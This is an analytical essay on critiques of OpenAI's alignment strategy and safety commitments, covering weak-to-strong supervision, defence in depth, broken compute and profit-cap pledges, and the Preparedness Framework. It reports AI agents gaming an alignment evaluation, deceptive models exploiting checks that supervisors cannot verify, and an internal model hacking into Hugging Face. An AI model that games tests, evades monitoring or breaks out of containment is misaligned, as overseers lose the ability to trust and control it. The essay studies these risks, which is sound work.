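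Leike had also cited a finding that separate peer reviews of the same paper agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept it. Mowshowitz called this "pretty terrible" and said it meant that at least one in eight verdicts was wrong. This is roughly right. If every paper has a correct verdict, exactly one review is wrong in the 23% of cases where two reviews disagree, so at least 11.5% of all verdicts are wrong. Sometimes both reviews will be wrong, which raises the rate. If reviews err independently with the same probability *p*, they disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which equals 0.23 when *p* is about 13%. If reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, the true rate could be much higher, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

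Even the 77% agreement rate may overstate how consistent the reviewers are. If a conference rejected three-quarters of papers, two reviewers who each accepted a random quarter would still agree 62.5% of the time.

But Mowshowitz's main argument is that safety depends on the tasks that are hard to evaluate, even if they are rare, rather than on the average error rate. Suppose that evaluation is easy for 99% of tasks and hard for 1%. The hard tasks would be a small problem if mistakes fell at random, but an AI that is trying to deceive its supervisors will do it where they can't check, and even an AI that is only training for high ratings will learn which errors people miss. This is a good argument about deceptive systems, but it applies less to an AI that makes honest mistakes, and it doesn't show how often alignment research is hard to evaluate.

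Leike conceded that it can be very hard to tell who is ahead in a game, but said it is very easy to tell who has won. Mowshowitz agreed that everybody can recognise checkmate, but he didn't think alignment had many outcomes that clear. A company has to judge an AI's actions while their consequences are still unfolding, which is more like judging a position in the middle of a game.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment at OpenAI before Leike's team existed, agreed with many of Leike's high-level points but thought the people supervising an AI faced a difficult choice. They can judge its proposed actions before it takes them, but then they will reject good ideas they don't understand, and their AI will fall behind less restricted ones. Or they can judge it by results, but then it gets its highest score by taking control of whatever measures the results. Christiano thought neither problem was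 serious yet in 2023, and that people might get a huge amount of research out of AI before the second one became serious. Mowshowitz found that hard to imagine, though not impossible. He noted that companies already accept the first problem with human employees, whose managers often forbid things they don't understand.

### Betting against the team

Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction site, had a market on whether the Superalignment team would judge that it had succeeded. Mowshowitz bet 25 units on NO, which lowered the probability by one percentage point, and he treated the odds as about 15%. He thought a real 15% chance of success would be "amazingly great".

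Mowshowitz described his NO bet as largely a bet on the team. The team would decide the outcome, so a NO bettor would lose if it solved the problem or wrongly believed it had. He was therefore predicting that the problem was too hard to solve in four years and that the team would be honest enough to notice. He bet YES in another market because he expected a significant but incremental breakthrough.

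Mowshowitz feared false success more than open failure because a company that wrongly thinks it has solved alignment will build the superintelligence. He thought plans like this one were especially likely to seem to work "right up until the moment it is too late". OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, so the market never got a proper test.

### Weak models supervising strong ones

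Mowshowitz wrote that if he were pursuing a plan like OpenAI's, he would start by trying to get a less capable system to align a more capable one. The Superalignment team did something close to this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in December 2023.

Burns and colleagues had a small model supervise a larger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising a smarter AI. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on a task with known answers, had it label new examples, and trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a version of GPT-4 on the correct answers, and measured how far training on the small model's labels moved GPT-4 from the small model's score toward that version's score. If the small model scored 60%, GPT-4 trained on correct answers scored 90%, and GPT-4 trained on the small model's labels scored 75%, it would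 have recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 usually did better than its supervisor, so it wasn't just copying its supervisor's mistakes. On language tasks, the team got it to recover nearly 80% of the gap by also rewarding it for sticking to confident answers when it disagreed with the labels. This put it at about GPT-3.5's level. But when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, simple training recovered only about 10%. That is discouraging, because RLHF relies on this kind of prediction.

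These early results were encouraging for Leike's side of the argument, but they were mostly about ability. The experiments tested whether a strong model would use knowledge it already had, and nothing suggests that GPT-4 was trying to mislead its supervisor. Burns and colleagues also warned that future models may be better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's errors.

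By 2026 AI systems were working on this problem themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision for five days, at a total cost of $18,000. According to Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Built AI to Solve Alignment. The AI Tried to Cheat* (2026), they scored 97% against 23% for human researchers but also tried to game the evaluation in four ways. Leike could point to the score and to the fact that people caught the cheating, but Mowshowitz could reply that nobody can know how many attempts they missed.

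In another 2026 study, Anthropic reported that automated researchers beat 28 experienced humans at fixing known alignment failures. Anthropic chose failures such as deception and jailbreaks partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. It also cited a warning from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2026) warns that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks people are bad at supervising, because they will miss its errors. Mowshowitz made a very similar point about the rare hard cases.

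In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separated running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what alignment means and how to measure it. He thought AI agents were on track to run many of the experiments. He counted benchmark design as conceptual work and said it was often the hardest part. If he is right, the Anthropic results come from the kind of research where Leike's argument was always strongest.

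### Methods that scale, and several at once

In 2025 OpenAI described its approach more generally. It would look for safety methods that improve as models become more capable, and it would use several safeguards so that one could catch what another missed, an approach it called defence in depth.

Mowshowitz was in "violent agreement" that safety methods must improve with intelligence, but asked which ones would. One candidate was deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about OpenAI's written rules before it answers. He thought it was great for everyday safety and would get better for a while, because a smarter model is better at working out what the rules mean. But he predicted disaster if a very capable system pushed hard on any fixed set of rules in situations their writers hadn't imagined. He also repeated his comparison to the game of telephone, saying that people can hope to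 copy their understanding into the next model, but that some of it is lost as it is copied from model to model.

Mowshowitz also approved of defence in depth, but thought OpenAI was relying on it too much. He worried that "in a crisis, all relevant correlations go to 1". If alignment training fails on a very capable model, the skills that help it fool the safety tests will also help it get around monitoring and any later safeguards. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose four safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past all four, but if they always fail together, one in ten does. Mowshowitz suggested treating the extra layers together as at most one "reroll", or second throw of the dice.

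Real safeguards will fall between those extremes. Mowshowitz expected the layers to work better against human misuse and against models that go wrong without trying to deceive anyone.

OpenAI's Boaz Barak put more trust in layers of defence and less in an automated researcher. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he wrote that people can't just hope an AI scientist will arrive and solve everything. He didn't expect a clear gap between when AI can do expert-level research on its own and when companies deploy powerful agents widely, so the researcher may not have time to do its work before then. He wanted defence in depth because he also doubted that one brilliant idea would solve safety. Mowshowitz thinks that without some deeper solution, the layers will fail together.

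### The automated researcher returns

OpenAI kept the idea of an automated researcher after the Superalignment team was gone, but made it a company-wide goal. In a 2025 livestream reported by The Information, Pachocki predicted AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was "making strong progress" towards the 2028 goal, according to Fortune (2026), which described a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. By then, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

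This is roughly what Mowshowitz had feared in 2023. Leike assured him then that the alignment team wasn't working on the capabilities such a researcher would need, but OpenAI as a whole now is. Pachocki wrote that the company could make its models better at mathematics but didn't prioritise this, because it felt more urgency about automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors. Mowshowitz replied that he would rather have AI that was worse at improving itself and better at mathematics or, preferably, medicine. He wrote that the apparent similarity between self-improving AI and an automated alignment researcher made matters worse, and that he saw no sign that OpenAI was trying to steer away from self-improving AI.

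The Superalignment team no longer exists, but the hope behind its plan remains. Christiano, who has recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his personal views in a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He thought that better grading of models' work would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Patel summarised the hope as being that AIs will work out the solution while they are rapidly improving themselves.

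## OpenAI's promises and its conduct

Alongside its safety plans, OpenAI made several promises that outsiders could later compare with what it did. Mowshowitz welcomed most of them at the time, but usually warned how they might fail.

| What OpenAI promised | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, for aligning superintelligence | People who knew the team's work say it never got close to this |
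| A cap on investors' returns | OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025 |
| To help a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI instead of racing it | The clause survived the 2025 restructuring |
| Independent audits before releases | Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI decides which releases need outside testing |
| To stop developing models that reach a "Critical" level of danger until it has adequate safeguards | Critics say a model reached that level in July 2026, and OpenAI did not answer them directly |

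### A fifth of the compute

When OpenAI announced Superalignment, it promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike thought this was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total. Mowshowitz wrote "Bravo", but pointed out that the promise covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI already had, not a fifth of what it would have later. He expected the company would need to commit more.

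If OpenAI's total compute tripled every year, after three years it would be 27 times what it was in 2023, and 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 0.7% of the total. The pledge also didn't specify how OpenAI would spread the compute over the four years. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that nobody told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. With the same growth, 5% a year would give the team less than 0.2% of the total in the fourth year.

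The team got neither that clarity nor the compute. About half a dozen people told Kahn that its regular quarterly budget gave it far less than 20%, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Most of them said the problem got worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, fired Altman and then had to take him back. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, the board fight can't explain why OpenAI broke the promise. OpenAI did not comment.

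These sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had not kept the pledge and called this "a very bad sign". He also quoted Zack Stein-Perlman, who didn't understand why people had ever considered the commitment big, since AI companies' use of compute was growing so fast. If Stein-Perlman was right, the pledge would have become easier to keep each year.

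### The resignations

Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI dissolved their Superalignment team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. Mowshowitz thought that personal fallout from the board fight might have explained these two departures, but he counted seven safety researchers who had left or been fired in six months. The Superalignment team had only about 20 people.

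Mowshowitz minded the loss of the team even though he had never expected its plan to work. He didn't expect research like weak-to-strong supervision to work on something like GPT-9, but he did expect it to be very useful for GPT-5. He therefore thought OpenAI was cutting work it would soon need, which was bad business as well as bad for safety.

Altman's first response was that Leike was right and OpenAI had a lot more to do. Mowshowitz called this about the most graceful thing Altman could have said, provided he followed through. In a longer statement, Altman and Brockman then said that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and worked hard to release GPT-4 safely. They said its safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and that it was fine if this delayed releases. They didn't mention the 20% pledge.

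Mowshowitz said he didn't see how the statement contained new information or addressed what Leike had said. He compared it to a diplomat's speeches in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, which turn out on careful analysis to have no content. This seems a little harsh, because people could later check the line about delays.

### The exit agreements

The same week, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing employees choose between staying silent about the company and keeping their equity. Their original paperwork said they would lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a "general release" within sixty days of leaving. Most employees would have expected a routine waiver of legal claims, but the document they received banned them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the ban existed.

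Altman apologised. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". He offered to fix the agreement for any former employee who contacted him. Mowshowitz thanked him for acknowledging the problem but flatly rejected his claim not to have known. Mowshowitz also thought it meant little that OpenAI had never carried out the threat, since apparently everyone had signed until Daniel Kokotajlo refused. Kokotajlo gave up equity that he said made up 85% of his family's net worth. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to restore that equity and release all current and former employees from the agreements without making them ask.

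The agreements matter for OpenAI's other promises because often only employees can tell whether the company is keeping those promises. Nobody outside the company could have measured, for example, how much compute the Superalignment team was getting. Mowshowitz concluded that former employees' silence was no longer strong evidence that they had no complaints.

### The charter and the profit cap

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman cited two features of OpenAI's structure that were supposed to give it good incentives. Its charter had a clause about helping other organisations advance safety instead of racing them late in AGI development. OpenAI also capped its investors' returns, so it would be less tempted to release something catastrophic for the sake of unlimited profit. Mowshowitz counted both among the "good things" in the statement, but warned that "Charters and profit limitations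 have a way of changing, including at OpenAI."

Not For Private Gain's *November update* records that in December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI backed down in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its new plan kept the nonprofit in control but removed the profit cap. Altman argued that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did in a world with many strong AGI companies.

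In *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* (2025), Mowshowitz answered a similar argument from an OpenAI employee. He thought a cap made sense as long as a few companies had real market power. If competition was nearly perfect, profits would be small anyway and a cap would do no harm. He still found the new plan acceptable in principle, since a normal share structure would make it easier to raise money. His conditions were that the nonprofit have effective control, receive a fair share of the profits and spend the money on its original mission.

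OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit remained in control and that its stake, worth about $130 billion, made it one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever. Mowshowitz replied with *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025), in which he estimated that the nonprofit, which had received 26% of the company, had lost more than $250 billion.

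Mowshowitz reasoned that under the old structure the nonprofit was entitled to everything above the investors' caps. He cited an estimate by the columnist Matt Levine that the caps totaled about $272 billion. If that figure is right, investors are paid first and OpenAI is eventually worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have had $728 billion under the old terms, compared with $260 billion from a 26% stake. Mowshowitz thought Levine's figure was too low, and a higher one would make the loss smaller.

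On the same assumptions, the nonprofit gets more under the new terms if OpenAI ends up worth less than about $368 billion. It gave up most of the money it would have received from a huge success. The cap existed to secure that money, since OpenAI had said that if it succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would go back to the world.

One of Mowshowitz's readers objected that investors had recently invested on the understanding that OpenAI would become a normal company, so it might have been worth far less without the change. Mowshowitz had argued in the post that OpenAI could have offered new investors uncapped shares without giving past ones hundreds of billions of dollars for nothing. He also doubted that those who had invested at a valuation below $200 billion would demand refunds when the company was worth $500 billion.

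He was much happier about control. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release without formal justification, even one that OpenAI's own risk rules would allow, and the committee may not consider profits or competition in deciding. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors. The charter's clause on helping rivals also survived. Mowshowitz wrote that these terms had "real teeth" and were better than he had expected. He thought they would matter more than the nonprofit's share of the money if they lasted and people used them wisely.

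These protections are narrower than before, though. According to Not For Private Gain, the mission used to come before profit in all of OpenAI's decisions, and now does so only in decisions about safety and security. How much the protections cover therefore depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. Mowshowitz also worried that the nonprofit and the company had the same directors at first, and he considered the nonprofit's board "essentially captured by Altman".

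By 2026, Mowshowitz no longer trusted OpenAI's unwritten commitments. *OpenAI #16* discusses an old pact in which Altman told Brockman and a third leader that he would resign if they both asked him to. Mowshowitz wrote, "By this point, we all know what an informal agreement like that is worth." OpenAI's 2025 safety terms are at least in a signed agreement with California's attorney general.

### Testing before release

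Altman had also written in 2023 that companies like OpenAI should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. In its first Preparedness Framework that December, OpenAI said it would test a model each time the effective compute used to train it doubled, whereas Anthropic had promised to test at every fourfold increase. OpenAI also said it wouldn't release a model whose risk was still High after safeguards, or continue developing one whose risk was still Critical. The company's leaders would make these decisions, but the board could overrule them.

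In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), Mowshowitz said the framework exceeded his expectations. He liked the frequent testing, the board's power and the plan to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", or dangers nobody had yet thought of. But he considered parts of it very vague. For example, a model's persuasive ability would count as High if it matched that of a "country-wide change agent". He wanted OpenAI to specify how many people the model could persuade, and under what conditions.

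Mowshowitz thought the Critical thresholds were too high. Under one of them, a model counted as Critical if it could copy itself out of OpenAI's computers despite the company's security. He pointed out that a model might already have done this by the time OpenAI found that it could. He wanted the company to stop whenever further training might plausibly take a model to Critical. He was even more alarmed that OpenAI could continue training a Critical model if its safeguards brought the risk down to High. He wrote "No no no no no!" and argued that training itself might be unsafe.

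He also proposed that the testing team, the company's safety advisers, its leaders and its board each have a veto over risky releases and further training. He noted that engineers had warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger but could only advise.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Less than a year earlier, Altman and Brockman had said that safety work could delay releases. In *OpenAI #13* (2025), Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's early record on release decisions had been "amazingly great", but that nobody could do this kind of testing properly in a few days. He also objected that OpenAI was testing different versions from the ones it released. He praised the people doing the work and blamed the rush partly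 on panic about the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Altman defended OpenAI's record in an interview at the TED conference that month, saying that its rollouts had worked and that everyone involved cared deeply about safety. But a good record from when testing took longer is fairly weak evidence of how well a few days of testing will work.

### The 2025 framework

OpenAI revised the framework that same month. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz described the revision as "on net like a step backwards", though he approved of several changes. He thought the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons now made more sense, and he was glad that OpenAI planned to start work on safeguards before models needed them.

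Of the changes, Mowshowitz most disliked OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion. OpenAI argued that the problem needed solutions across society and that its other policies already restricted political manipulation. It also said persuasion didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. He thought this was because the rules covered only harms that were immediate or irreversible, and he replied that persuasion could easily become irreversible, because the people who would need to act might have been persuaded not to. The new version also dropped unknown unknowns as a category.

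Mowshowitz also objected to one of OpenAI's tests for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would count as Critical if it helped produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (OpenAI's example was four weeks), for several months in a row. He argued that after three months at that pace, OpenAI would already have three new generations before it knew that the first model was Critical. He added that he had been told this was only a backup test, alongside one for a superhuman AI researcher.

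The framework also let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge the change, remain more careful than the competitor and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Mowshowitz thought this was reasonable and especially liked the public acknowledgment. But he worried that two companies might each claim the other was the reckless one, so he suggested having a trusted outsider compare them.

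His main objection was that OpenAI's leaders could still approve a release against their advisers' recommendation, or rewrite the rules. Altman had once said companies should submit to outside testing, but it now depended on OpenAI deciding that a release warranted it. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for making clear that the document committed it to nothing, which he thought was much better than pretending. Six months later, the restructuring gave the Safety and Security Committee something close to one of the vetoes he had wanted, though its explicit power to halt applied only to releases.

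### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was using internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI thought the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, agreed, saying the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown software flaws.

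Under the 2025 framework, a model can reach that threshold in two ways. It can find and exploit such flaws in many well-defended systems, which a single break-in can't establish, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from beginning to end, given only a general goal. The critics' case is stronger on the second test. If they were right, OpenAI was bound by its promise to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Platformer asked whether the model qualified and got no response (*A big week for AI denialism*, 2026). In a statement quoted in *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* (2026), OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review overseen by the Safety and Security Committee.

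Mowshowitz had warned about this kind of situation in 2023, when he wrote that he wasn't comfortable with OpenAI training a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, "or letting it hang out internally". In 2025 he wrote that he knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate for Critical models, and asked OpenAI to say so if it agreed. The framework allowed OpenAI to argue that a model was safe because containment left it no way to cause harm. Mowshowitz doubted that argument, and the breach supports his doubt.
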